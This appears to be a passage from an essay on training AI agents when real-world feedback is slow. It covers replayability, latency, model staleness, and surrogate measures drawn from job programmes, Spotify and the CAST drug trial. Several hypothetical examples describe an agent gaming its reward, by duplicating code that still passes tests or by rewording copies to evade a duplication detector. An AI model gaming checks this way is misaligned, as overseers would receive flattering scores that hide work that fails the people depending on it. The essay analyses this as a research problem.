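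With so few tests, the true success rate at eight steps could plausibly be from about 11% to 47%. The model was also trained by supervised imitation of correct actions, so the experiment didn't directly test exploration or credit assignment in reinforcement learning. Still, it shows that perfect performance on short tasks can be a poor guide to performance on longer ones. The long tasks were not too hard for a model of this size, because training on sixteen-step examples led to 17 successes in 20 tests.

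Compounding errors can't be the whole explanation. Nie and colleagues also tested single decisions, restoring a correct history before each one so that earlier mistakes didn't matter. In the later steps of sixteen-step tasks, the model chose correctly 50.4% of the time, about as well as guessing between two options. When they hid the contents of all tables except those needed for the next action, accuracy rose to 98.3%, and the same model completed 18 of the 20 tasks. It had learned the steps but couldn't identify the right one with so many tables visible.

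Hiding tables also helps partly because it shows the model which ones matter. When the model got the names of the relevant tables as a hint, it completed seven of 20 tasks with everything visible and 19 with the other tables' contents hidden. Showing only the two newest tables, which requires no knowledge of the right answer, raised the score to at most four of 20. An agent that summarises its own history is closer to this last case, since nobody tells it what it will need.

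Kim and colleagues reported the opposite, that agents trained with reduced horizons often managed longer tasks without further training. The kind of task may explain the difference. A long Sudoku becomes a shorter one as the agent fills in cells, so most of it is familiar to the agent. A long table-processing job starts out familiar but becomes less so as tables accumulate, which breaks the condition in Myers and colleagues' proof. Real projects are usually more like table processing, since a codebase, for example, accumulates decisions over the years.

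Adding longer examples doesn't always solve the problem either. Nie and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model on ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science experiments. After training on short tasks alone, it completed 26 of 30 attempts at short tasks and 5 of 30 at long ones. A version trained on all lengths chose the expected action more often (82% of the time, compared with 70%), but completed only 27 of 90 attempts, compared with 46 for the version trained on short tasks. The two training sets also differed in other ways, so length may not be the cause. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) reports that agents trained on longer records were better at recovering from trouble, but sometimes kept working on a script that was already good enough and broke it.

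The most capable systems have this problem too. *LongPuzzleBench* (2026) tested ten agents on visual puzzles, and all of them performed worse as the puzzles required more steps. From one position in a puzzle about sorting nuts and bolts, GPT-6 Astra needed 65 moves where a human needed 431, but in another puzzle, no agent cleared more than four of the eight hard levels in any attempt, while the human cleared them all. The decline can also be abrupt. *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (2026) reports that one extra step can make an agent lose track of a situation it had been tracking well, so good results at one length don't guarantee similar results at a slightly longer one.

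### Fewer decisions, the same wait

Whether these methods can replace long episodes depends on what makes the episodes long. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that took 98 actions in 22 minutes and made only two changes outside its own workspace, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person. A hierarchy could reduce the 98 actions to five decisions, but the message would still have reached the wrong person, and any trouble it caused would take just as long to discover.

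For the billing program, a good planner might need 20 decisions instead of 1,000, and training might need far fewer attempts. But the tax rules still change in three years. If the score depends on what happens then, 90 consecutive rounds of training would take 270 years, no matter how many decisions each attempt contained, so the horizon gap doesn't shrink. HiMAC has the same limitation on a small scale, since it scores a plan only after the executor has carried it out.

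The options equation lets an agent update its estimate as soon as an option ends, using the estimated value of the state it has reached, without waiting for the end of the task. In the example, the agent could learn from a finished module on the first afternoon. But it would need to know how valuable that module was for a program that has to last three years. That estimate could come from earlier programs whose fate is already known, or from somebody's judgement. Until one of these is available, the update can't carry accurate information about the third year.

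Rewarding subgoals directly avoids the wait for the outcome, but somebody has to choose something to measure now in its place. This is easy in a maze or a Sudoku, where anyone can check whether a square is closer to the exit or a block of cells is correct. For the billing program, a developer might reward each module that passes its tests. An agent could then copy the same tax rate into twelve files and still pass every test and earn every reward. A programmer who had to change the rate three years later would need to find all twelve copies.

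The developer could add a subgoal that penalises duplicated code. This would probably help, but it would be another guess about what makes software easy to change. Training a product on component tasks, as Lambert suspected was done for Deep Research, also relies on guesses, because someone has to decide which components to practise and what counts as doing them well. These choices are surrogates for the final outcome, and to find out whether a new surrogate works, a developer has to compare it with programs old enough to have needed changing.

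## Does the pace of real-world feedback set a ceiling?

More computation and better planning don't make a slow result arrive sooner, and several writers have argued that this limits how far AI can improve through practice. But their arguments mix results that are slow to arrive with results that arrive quickly but are hard to collect in large numbers.

### Tasks that nobody can replay

Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), asked why agents had improved much more slowly at using ordinary websites and applications than at coding, even though a program can easily check whether an agent ordered the right item or submitted a tax return. He thought an underrated reason was that agents can't practise these tasks in bulk. A thousand coding agents can each work on an identical copy of a repository, but a thousand agents can't rehearse the same Amazon checkout,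 because Amazon would detect and block them.

Patel called the missing property "grindability". A task is grindable if many attempts can run in parallel in a simulator that starts from the same state each time and responds in the same way. He expected developers to make computer use grindable by building copies of applications such as Slack and Gmail, especially once AI could write them. But he saw no such solution for winning a court case, getting a candidate elected or building a company. These outcomes may take months or years, and nobody can rerun an election a thousand times with small changes to find out which decision won it.

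GRPO depends on replay because it compares attempts at the same task. If a lawsuit can happen only once, the group has one member and the advantage is zero whether the agent wins or loses. A developer could use other lawsuits for comparison, but they would have different judges and evidence, so it would take many more of them to tell whether the agent's decisions mattered.

Patel's examples also include a profitable day of trading, where the result is known by the evening but nobody can trade the same day again. With the billing program, a developer could easily have an agent write a thousand versions from the same specification, but it would still take three years to learn which ones were maintainable. An election is both slow to produce a result and impossible to repeat.

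### Learning that has to happen at work

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Both improved through a loop in which better performance produced better data, which improved performance again. This took a few hours for AlphaZero but more than two decades for self-driving cars, because safety limited how much larger each round of driving could be than the last.

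They expect similar loops in most work that is hard to simulate and in which mistakes have serious consequences. Organisations don't write down much of what they know, so an AI system may have to learn it on the job, sometimes separately in each organisation. Privacy rules can prevent developers from pooling the results. New knowledge about medicine or economic policy may require experiments on people, and they argue that societies probably won't, and shouldn't, let AI developers expand such experiments rapidly. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan wrote that learning from the internet is over and that AI now has to learn by doing.

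The self-driving example is weaker evidence about delay than it appears. When a car brakes too late, the result is clear within seconds. Progress was slow because companies could safely put only so many cars on the road and had to use each round of driving to show that the cars were ready for the next. More cars would have helped, but running more billing programs would not make the tax change happen sooner. Most of the obstacles Narayanan and Kapoor describe likewise limit how many trials a developer can run.

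Their argument is also compatible with agents working for long periods. In a May 2026 post for their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan worked with three colleagues to examine Google's claim that a team of agents had built an operating system for $916. They criticised the missing details but accepted that evidence was mounting that agents could work on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. The limits they emphasise are the time it takes to build products, reorganise work and satisfy regulators. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that many such limits lie outside AI systems, so they would remain even if AI began improving itself.

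### More results, none of them sooner

Engineers distinguish throughput, the number of results that arrive in a given time, from latency, the time between an action and its result. Parallel trials raise throughput but don't reduce latency. If a developer starts a thousand billing programs today instead of one, a thousand results will arrive instead of one, but they will still take three years.

A thousand results are much more useful than one. Detecting a helpful habit took about 1,300 attempts in the earlier example, and with that many programs running in parallel, a developer could do it after a single three-year wait. But if the answer suggests a new question, that question needs another three years. When k rounds of trials have to follow one another and each takes time D, the total time can't be less than:

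k × D

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, imagines millions of copies of an AI system that is more capable than a Nobel Prize winner and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He expects it to compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10, but he is very sceptical that it could fit 100 years into one. Experiments take a certain amount of time, and researchers need to repeat them an "irreducible" number of times to learn what they can't deduce. Massive parallelism could add to progress within those limits.

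His forecast is optimistic because he thinks k is often small. Many discoveries in biology don't depend on one another, so scientists could pursue them simultaneously. Good experimental design can also reduce the number of rounds. Suppose a developer wants to know whether each of ten coding habits makes software easier to maintain. Testing them one after another would take 30 years. The developer could instead answer all ten questions in three years by ordering one program for each of the 1,024 possible combinations of habits, then comparing the 512 programs that use a given habit with the 512 that don't.

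This works only for questions that somebody thought to ask at the start. Reinforcement learning gets much of its power from new behaviour that appears during training, which the next round can test and refine. A developer can't include a habit in the first round if the agent will discover it only after the fifth.

### Alibaba's timings, stretched to a year

The flagship run in Wang and colleagues' repository training made 48 policy updates in 75.42 hours. In most of its groups, the longest attempt took at least four hours, and the top category in their chart of durations starts at 4.45 hours. The whole run therefore lasted 17 to 19 times as long as one of these long attempts. If such an attempt took a year and everything else stretched in proportion, the same 48 updates would take 17 to 19 years.

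That estimate is calculated from Wang and colleagues' timings and is not their own forecast. A different training method might need fewer updates, but extra machines wouldn't help much. If the flagship made three updates between releases of new weights, as the smaller model did, its run had 16 rounds of about 4.7 hours each. A round would then have been only slightly longer than its slowest attempts, leaving little waiting time that more GPUs could cut.

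A developer could also refuse to slow down. At the flagship's pace of one update every 1.57 hours, the model would go through about 5,600 updates between starting a year-long attempt and learning from it, compared with 107 for the week-long attempt considered earlier. In general:

staleness ≈ outcome delay / time between updates

For a given delay, a developer can reduce staleness only by updating the model less often. If feedback takes a year to arrive, the model must therefore either train very slowly or learn from the actions of a very different model.

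### How quickly episodes can lengthen

Latency also limits how long training episodes can keep growing exponentially. If a six-month episode finishes today, one that started on the same date and finishes tomorrow will be one day longer. An episode finishing tomorrow could be two days longer only if it had started a day earlier. Developers can't keep relying on earlier start dates, so the longest finished episode can't keep growing by more than a day per day.

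Let L be the length of the longest finished episode and T its doubling time. Under exponential growth, L increases at a rate of L × ln 2 / T. This rate can't stay above 1, so exponential growth has to end at:

L = T / ln 2

With a doubling time of four months, the limit is about 5.8 months. To see why, suppose a 5.8-month episode finishes and one twice as long finishes four months later. The longer episode would have had to start almost two months before the shorter one.

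The four-month doubling time is borrowed from task horizons for illustration, and nobody has measured a steady doubling time for training episodes. Faster growth lowers the limit on episode length. The limit would be about 128 days with a doubling time of 89 days and 283 days with one of 196 days, the other two figures given for task horizons. Task horizons have no such limit because they measure human labour.

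The limit is still some way off. Going from four hours to 5.8 months takes about ten doublings, or 40 months at four months each, so episodes growing at this rate from October 2026 would reach it in early 2030. After that, growth could continue at a day per day:

| Episode length | If doubling every four months could continue | With growth limited to a day per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 44 months | 46 months |
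| 3 years | 51 months | 70 months |
| 5 years | 54 months | 94 months |
| 10 years | 58 months | 154 months |

For outcomes that take a year, the limit hardly matters. For those that take ten, it adds about eight years.

The calculation assumes that episodes run in the real world and that developers start longer ones only when the trend requires them. A developer who started a five-year episode today would have the result in 60 months, well before the 94 months in the table. So waiting doesn't limit how long an episode can eventually be, but someone has to start long episodes years before they are useful, with whatever model exists at the time. If the record length grows by a full day each day, every new record also comes from attempts that started on the same date, by the same increasingly outdated model.

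### Old results about old models

Developers rarely keep a model for long enough to learn from slow outcomes. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 three months later. At that pace, about a dozen models would come out in the time it takes to see how well a program holds up over three years. If GPT-4 had written a billing program when it came out in March 2023, the three-year result would have arrived in March 2026. By then, Opus 4.6 had a task horizon about 200 times as long as GPT-4's, and much of the feedback would have been about mistakes that newer models no longer made.

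The world also changes during the wait for feedback. In three years, agents may do most software maintenance. A tax rate copied into twelve files is a nuisance for a human programmer but might be trivial for an agent that can reliably find every copy. Results from software that people maintained would accurately show what made it maintainable for them, but training on those results could teach a new model to avoid a problem that no longer mattered.

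Competition makes slow feedback a bigger problem. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), a published conversation, Narayanan doubted that "running a successful company" was a fixed skill, because success depends on having an edge over everyone else. Cotra agreed that the standard would rise as rival companies adopted AI too. A strategy that succeeded three years ago may have worked because few competitors were using it. Waiting longer for a clearer result doesn't help if the best strategy has changed by then.

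Some lessons from slow feedback stay true. For example, how quickly steel corrodes doesn't depend on which model chose the steel. Lessons are most likely to go out of date when the result depends on the model's own habits, or on people and companies that react to what others do.

### How long results take in practice

The delay is short when the result is a user's immediate response. The company that makes the code editor Cursor reported in 2025 that it was repeatedly retraining its autocomplete model on whether users accepted its suggestions. Releasing a new version and collecting enough data for the next update took one and a half to two hours. This was possible because Cursor had a huge number of users, most of whom accept or reject a suggestion within seconds. But a user's acceptance of a line of code is very weak evidence that anyone will be able to maintain it three years later.

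Other products could use more of this information. Patel estimates that AI companies spend 30 to 50% of their computation on serving users, and he complains that this does almost nothing to improve the models. He argues that models encounter what really happens inside organisations, and their own typical mistakes there, only in deployment. Training on such experience would give developers more real results, including some that take a long time to arrive, if they tracked a job for long enough.

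Automated laboratories have a longer cycle. In early 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed experiments for a robotic laboratory to find cheaper ways of making proteins outside living cells. The laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures, but it did so in six rounds, so GPT-5 had only five chances to change its designs in response to results. When an experiment needs living cells, robots can prepare more samples and work through the night, but this doesn't make the cells grow faster.

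Amodei estimates that biological experiments can take days or weeks on cells, months or more on animals, and often years on people, or decades for long-term outcomes. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months, which was unusually fast. The table applies Alibaba's proportions to specific delays, most chosen from Amodei's ranges. The last two columns are calculations because nobody has trained a model this way.

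| Result | Delay | Time for 48 updates | Staleness at one update every 94 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell experiment | 1 week | 17 to 19 weeks | 107 updates |
| Animal experiment | 3 months | 4.2 to 4.7 years | 1,400 updates |
| COVID-19 vaccine approval | 9 months | 13 to 14 years | 4,200 updates |
| Maintainability of the billing program | 3 years | 51 to 57 years | 16,700 updates |
| Long-term study of people | 10 years | 170 to 189 years | 56,000 updates |

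Training on week-long cell experiments looks slow but possible. With animal experiments, a run with the usual number of updates would outlast several generations of models. Training the way Alibaba does, with dozens of updates that each depend on new results, seems unrealistic for anything slower.

### Staggered trials

A developer can start a new batch of year-long trials before the previous one finishes. With a new batch every week, the first results would arrive after a year and more would follow weekly. The developer could make an update from each batch and complete all 48 in less than two years instead of 17 to 19.

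But the first update would come in week 52, and the attempts used for the 48th update would have started in week 47. All 48 updates would therefore be based on the original model's behaviour, as if the developer had collected a single large batch. Results from the first updated model would start to arrive only at the end of the second year. Five years of staggered trials would produce more than 200 updates, but only four or five complete cycles of acting, seeing the result and acting differently.

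This could still be worthwhile, because a steady supply of results would show whether older models' work was holding up and let developers correct large, persistent mistakes. It would be much less useful for the gradual refinement that makes reinforcement learning effective on tasks with fast feedback.

### Handing results to a successor

A model can learn from the results of another model's work. If the programs with duplicated tax rates turn out to be hard to change, a developer can show that record to a model that didn't exist when the programs were written. People likewise learn from the failures of companies they never worked for.

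Knowledge of how the world responds to an action carries over best to a successor model. Credit for individual decisions carries over less well, because the successor might never have made the decisions that led to the result. From a record of a bad merger, it may learn why such mergers fail, but not whether the merger it would have proposed instead would have succeeded. How much a model can learn from real or simulated records, and whether early indicators can replace the final result, are separate questions.

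Patel attributes another possibility to optimists about current methods. New employees are often said to need six months or more to become productive, and an AI system that could keep six months of work in its context window might learn a job as they do, without any change to its weights. It could then respond to each result as it came and pass on notes to the next model. Patel doubts that this can replace training, because an ever-growing record doesn't scale across millions of users and the lessons would be lost unless they got back into the weights. Even if he is wrong, the system would have to work for three years before its own experience included how a program turned out after three years.

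### Making the world faster

Some delays can shrink. Amodei thinks limits that are fixed in the short run often become more flexible later. For example, scientists might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals, which by his rough figures would cut the wait from months to days or weeks. *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a reply to his essay on LessWrong, questions how anyone could be confident that most of his bottlenecks can't be bypassed.

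More effective drugs can shorten clinical trials, but they can't remove every delay. Amodei says trials are slow in large part because they test drugs that barely work, which takes very large studies. The number of patients needed falls with the square of the effect size, so a drug with twice the effect needs about a quarter as many. Recruiting them takes less time, and a large benefit may become visible earlier. Amodei thinks regulators could have approved the mRNA vaccines in about two months instead of nine, and that very effective drugs could plausibly take a year from start to finish. A few rounds at that speed would fit into his 5 to 10 years. But a trial still has to run for ten years to observe side effects that take ten years to appear, and he acknowledges that research on ageing needs a faster way to get results because ageing takes decades.

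AI research has much shorter delays. Wang and colleagues' flagship run took just over three days, about 19 times as long as a four-hour episode, while the billing program's three-year outcome takes about 6,600 times as long. Slow feedback would therefore limit AI research much less than it would limit medicine or politics. *Lab vs. Life* identifies this as a central difference between Narayanan and Kapoor's view and *AI 2027*, a scenario in which developers create superintelligence in relative isolation in a laboratory. Cotra told Narayanan that she worried about a similar scenario, in which companies use AI mostly to speed up AI research and only later apply the much stronger AI to the outside world.

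Whether that could work depends on how well skills learned from fast feedback transfer to slow tasks. Narayanan agreed that strong generalisation from games to open-ended tasks, or convincing simulations, would be evidence against his speed limit. He thought the most persuasive evidence would be a real-world ability developed entirely or mostly in a laboratory, such as driving or drafting an effective legal complaint after talking to the client. Patel saw a hint that skills may transfer poorly in an interview with Amodei, who had said that models may perform worse on longer contexts than they were trained on. Patel admitted that he might be reading too much into the remark. It also concerns how much text a model handles, not how long a result takes to arrive.

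Cotra suggested that, with transfer from ten million practice attempts at video games, a model might need only 10,000 examples of long real-world work to become a lawyer, instead of 10 million. Those numbers were illustrative, but a thousandfold reduction would greatly ease the throughput problem, because real courts could supply 10,000 lawsuits. If each lawsuit took two years, though, the first verdict would still take two years to arrive.

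## Can early indicators stand in for outcomes that take years?

A developer who can't wait two years for a verdict, or three for a change in the tax rules, can measure an earlier result that predicts the final one. Medical researchers have done this for decades. Lowering a patient's blood pressure brings no immediate benefit, but trials have shown that it reduces the risk of heart attack and stroke. So a new blood pressure drug only had to lower blood pressure to succeed in a trial, as Ellenberg explained in *Surrogate endpoints* (1993).

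Blood pressure is a surrogate here, an early measurement used in place of a later outcome. The subgoal rewards discussed earlier are also surrogates, but developers mostly choose them by judgement. Statisticians have developed ways to weigh surrogates using data and worked out when the results can be trusted.

### Predicting the late result from older records

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measurements into one prediction of the late outcome:

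index(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

The index is the average late outcome among older cases with the same early measurements and the same information known beforehand. A researcher estimates it from the older records, calculates it for everyone in a new experiment, and compares the treatment group's average with the control group's. This requires no late outcomes from the new experiment and no record of who got which treatment in the older data.

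Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new version of an agent writes billing programs that are easier to adapt after three years. In records of older programs, each extra percentage point of duplicated code is associated with four more hours of work after three years. Each extra hour that a newcomer needs for a small change in the first month is associated with ten more hours of that later work. The new version's programs have five percentage points less duplication, but small changes take a newcomer an hour longer. The predicted effect is −5 × 4 + 1 × 10 = −10, or ten fewer hours of work per program.

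For this prediction to be right, the two groups in the experiment must differ only by chance or in ways that X captures. Random assignment takes care of that. The method also needs two stronger conditions. With W for the treatment and P for the data set a case comes from (the experiment or the older records), they are:

Surrogacy: W ⊥ Y | S, X (within the experiment)

Comparability: P ⊥ Y | S, X

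The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and the bar means "once we know". Surrogacy requires the treatment to affect the outcome only through the early measurements. If two programs have the same duplication and the same first-month result, knowing which version wrote them must not help predict how they turn out later. Comparability requires the same early measurements to predict the same late outcome in both data sets. It fails if agents take over maintenance and cope easily with duplicated code, because the old figure of four hours per point no longer applies.

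An early indicator can also fail as a surrogate when a hidden cause affects both the indicator and the long-term outcome. A clear specification, for example, might make a program both tidy and durable, so past data would show tidy programs lasting longer even if tidiness had no effect. An agent that learned only to tidy its code would then get credit for durability that came from clear specifications. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) modifies the method to deal with unobserved causes of this kind.

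Athey and colleagues prove that the conditions can't be tested as long as the experiment lacks late outcomes. More early data can make the prediction more precise but can't show that it is wrong.

### Nine years of employment records

Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a programme that California introduced in the 1980s to help welfare recipients find work. A randomised trial in Riverside County assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group. Employment records cover the next 36 quarters, or nine years. Over that time, the programme raised the average quarterly employment rate by 6.4 percentage points (standard error 1.2).

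Athey and colleagues tested whether someone could have predicted this figure much earlier. They set aside Riverside's late results and estimated the index from 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego. As surrogates, they used employment, earnings and welfare receipt in the first few quarters. The table compares the resulting estimates with a naive estimate that assumes the average effect so far will last. All figures are in percentage points, and the correct answer is 6.4.

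| Quarters observed | Naive estimate | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

The naive estimate was far too high because the programme's effect was large at first and then shrank. Riverside urged people to take any job they could find, while the other counties put more weight on training. Even so, the other counties' records showed roughly how much an early job was worth later. With six quarters of data, the index also estimated the gain in quarterly earnings at $239, close to the true $249.

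Since Athey and colleagues had the late results, they could also test the conditions. Surrogacy failed clearly with one quarter of data but passed with six. Comparability failed with six quarters because people in Riverside worked slightly less in the long run than people elsewhere with the same early records. The estimate was still accurate, perhaps because an error that affects both groups equally cancels out in the difference between them. Without assuming comparability, the six-quarter data were consistent with anything from a loss of 7.6 points to a gain of 19.4. The accuracy therefore came largely from an assumption that had failed its test, which is a reason not to expect similar accuracy elsewhere.

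The test was also easier than it looks, because the outcome is an average over 36 quarters and the first six make up a sixth of it. Duplicated code, by contrast, is not part of the hours someone will spend on a program three years later. An analyst in 1990 also wouldn't have known that six quarters were enough. *Orthogonal Learner for Estimating Heterogeneous Long-Term Treatment Effects* (2026), which reanalyses the GAIN data, finds that errors keep falling as the number of quarters rises from two to twelve. Athey and colleagues suggest building a public library of indices that have matched late outcomes in several studies. This would help with the next job programme, but the library would take years of late outcomes to build.

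### Learning from the next estimate

Reinforcement learning has its own version of the surrogate index, the value function, which estimates the return from a state onwards:

V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)]

Here r is the next reward and s′ is the next state. As with options, an agent can use each estimate to correct the one before it, which researchers call bootstrapping.

In this example, someone inspects a billing program when it is finished, after one year and after two. At three years, the agent receives a reward of 1 if the program is easy to adapt and 0 if not. There are no other rewards, and γ is 1. The agent's estimates of this reward, one for each inspection, start at 0. Each update moves an estimate halfway towards the one for the next inspection, or towards the actual reward if there are no more inspections. The table shows how the estimates change as the agent learns from three successful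 programs in turn.

| | Finished | One year old | Two years old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After program 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After program 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| After program 3 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.875 |

The first success changes only the estimate for two-year-old programs. The estimate for a finished program doesn't change until the third success. After that, the agent can learn faster. When a fourth program turns one, the agent can move its estimate for finished programs from 0.125 halfway towards 0.5, to 0.3125, two years before that program's outcome is known. If the states also recorded how much code was duplicated, the agent could start to learn about duplication after one year instead of three.

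But the estimates still have to be checked against real outcomes. Suppose a developer sets all three estimates to 0.9 and never observes a three-year-old program. Every update compares 0.9 with 0.9 and changes nothing, even if only 30% of programs succeed. In Park and colleagues' combination lock, neighbouring estimates also stayed consistent with each other while drifting away from the truth.

One way around this is to assume that the world keeps working as it does now. *Semiparametric Double Reinforcement Learning with Applications to Long-Term Causal Inference* (2025) describes methods that use a short experiment to learn how one state leads to the next and then project the same dynamics forward. If 2% of billing programs need rewriting in their first quarter, and the rate never changes, 78% will go three years without a rewrite. If the rate doubles after the first year, 67% will. The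 short experiment would look the same in both cases. The state must also contain everything from the past that matters for the future, an assumption called the Markov property. Battocchi, Dillon and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments*, rely on a similar assumption to extend the surrogate index to new treatments when the long records cover only old ones. A developer with a new model and records of older models' work would be in that position.

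### Podcasts and a 60-day wait

Spotify uses early indicators to make decisions at a very large scale. It wants to recommend podcasts that people keep returning to, and measures this by the number of days they listen in the 60 days after discovering a show. For a new show, that figure isn't available for two months.

*Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that updates its prediction of the 60-day total, and its uncertainty about that prediction, as each day's listening data arrives. The model used complete 60-day records of older shows to learn how early listening relates to later listening. Its predictions for new shows were fairly accurate after ten days.

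In simulations built from 8.77 million listening records, an algorithm using this model did only slightly worse than a hypothetical one that received all 60 days of data at once. Another algorithm used whether the listener came back on the second day as a simple surrogate, and it kept making poor recommendations however long it ran. When Zhang and colleagues replaced what the model had learned from older shows with a generic starting assumption, the algorithm did about as badly as one that waited the full 60 days. It still received the same daily data, so nearly all the benefit of early feedback depended on long-term outcomes that Spotify had already collected.

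Spotify then ran a two-month experiment on a shelf of podcast recommendations. The control system learned how well a show kept its listeners only from people who had discovered it at least 60 days earlier. The new system also learned from the incomplete records of people who had discovered it more recently. For recently released shows, each recommendation displayed led to nearly 30% more discoveries and over 50% more listening time in the following 60 days. Across all shows, listening time per recommendation rose by more than 10%, although discoveries fell slightly. Spotify later adopted the method for all its users.

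This is good evidence that a working system can use surrogates instead of waiting two months for the outcome, but the conditions were favourable. Early listening is part of the 60-day total, just as early employment was part of GAIN's outcome. New podcasts also resemble old ones, and the system can only choose between shows that other people have made, so it can't produce one designed to bring listeners back for ten days but no longer. An agent that writes software has much more freedom to produce good early measurements without a good outcome.

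*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) comes closer to three years. It used a surrogate index to decide which customers a company should target and checked the results against 18 months of revenue. After the first month, the index gave estimates indistinguishable from those based on the full 18 months. Decisions based directly on one to six months of revenue did not detectably beat the company's existing approach.

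### Drugs that suppressed the symptom

The best-known failure of a surrogate had a convincing mechanism behind it. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that a heart attack can leave the heart prone to extra beats, which can turn into a fatal loss of rhythm. Drugs that suppressed the extra beats therefore seemed likely to save lives.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began testing this in 1987. It included only patients whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed, so the surrogate had already improved in everyone, and gave them either one of the drugs or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%), according to Journal Watch. The investigators stopped giving both drugs in 1989. They continued with a third, moricizine, but ended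 that part of the trial in 1992 because it also raised mortality while suppressing the extra beats, as *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* recounts.

The drugs could themselves cause deadly rhythm disturbances, which the count of extra beats didn't capture. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of patients with many extra beats die and 4% of those with few do. A drug that moves everyone from the first group to the second appears to save six patients in a hundred. If it also kills eight in a hundred directly, the death rate rises to 12%, but the surrogate still shows a benefit. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *Heterogeneity of surrogate outcome measures used in critical care studies* describes another example, in which a drug for severe sepsis helped more patients out of shock within 72 hours but increased the number who died.

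Such reversals seem to be uncommon on online platforms, which have far more data. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts, most of them from 15 platforms, who agreed that short-term and long-term effects are usually in the same direction. In 200 experiments at Netflix, for example, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

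The exceptions often involve quality. Facebook once removed some of the filters against clickbait and similar content for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as "trashy", watch time fell by 0.5% in the first three weeks, but by three months it was higher than in a comparison group.

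Maintainability is also a matter of quality, and shortcuts can make a program look better at first, so the Netflix figure may be too optimistic for the billing program. The figure also comes from changes that people designed, whereas reinforcement learning searches for whatever raises the score.

### When training pursues the surrogate

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. One reason is selection. Suppose that a tool for detecting duplicated code gives one program in a thousand a false perfect score because the program's formatting happens to hide all the copies. A sample of ten programs has about a 1% chance of including such a program, while a sample of 10,000 almost certainly includes at least one. Reinforcement learning would then make this formatting more common, and it could become the agent's normal way of writing code.

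The harm from selecting on a score depends on how its errors are distributed. If the score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, and both follow the same bell curve, half of any improvement in the score is real, however far the selection goes. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) analyses the case where extreme errors are more common than extreme quality. The highest scores then come mostly from errors, so further optimization stops improving the true result and in the worst cases makes it worse.

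Optimization can also change the cause of a good score. One of the workshop's experts described a team that finds users who are active after seven days tend to be active after 60. The team starts sending everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day seven rises, but it no longer reflects interest in the product and so doesn't predict activity on day 60. In the terms used by Athey and colleagues, comparability has failed, because the same early measurement now has a different cause. An agent rewarded for low duplication could do something similar by rewording each copy of the tax rate until the tool no longer detected the copies.

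Language-model training has the same problem with reward models, networks trained to predict human preferences. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* cites work by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which heavy optimization against an imperfect reward model eventually lowered the score from a better reward model. The same happened without training, when they generated many answers and picked the one the imperfect model scored highest.

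A surrogate can still be useful for a long time before this happens. Ting and Hung (2025), in *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Long-Term Experimentation*, model a company that repeatedly adjusts a setting x and keeps the changes that appear to help. The true outcome is best at x = 0, but the surrogate is best at x = μ. In the long run, the average loss is:

½r(μ² + v)

Here r measures how quickly results worsen away from the best setting, and v is the variation caused by noisy experiments. With μ = 5 and no noise, a company that starts at x = 100 cuts its loss from 5,000r to 12.5r by following the surrogate. A company that starts at x = 3, already close to the best setting, also moves to 5, and its loss rises from 4.5r to 12.5r. Ting and Hung conclude that a biased surrogate can be worth using if it is much less noisy than the true outcome, but that bias matters more as a system improves.

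In their model, the surrogate's best setting is fixed, so the damage is limited. But an agent that can invent new behaviour may keep finding new ways to raise the score. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that this effect depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment. A correlation in old data can't show in advance whether it will occur.

### Checking against late results

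A developer can keep using a surrogate while occasionally waiting to measure the real outcome. Sigerson and colleagues report broad agreement that nobody can validate a surrogate without some long experiments, and that even a few are very valuable. These experiments can show whether a surrogate points in the right direction. Estimating the weights for an index of several early measurements is harder. If the weights are learned purely from experiments, the index needs at least as many long experiments as it has components. An index of ten early measurements of code quality would need at least ten three-year comparisons between ways of writing programs, although these could run at the same time.

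A successful check of a surrogate applies only to similar cases. An index that works for notifications may be misleading for changes to a ranking algorithm, and it can go out of date as the notifications change. Companies also tend to stop experiments that are clearly going badly, so they have little evidence on whether their surrogates predict bad outcomes as well as they predict good ones. Long-term results can also be applied too broadly. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors wrongly extended CAST's findings from heart attack survivors to people with quite different heart conditions.

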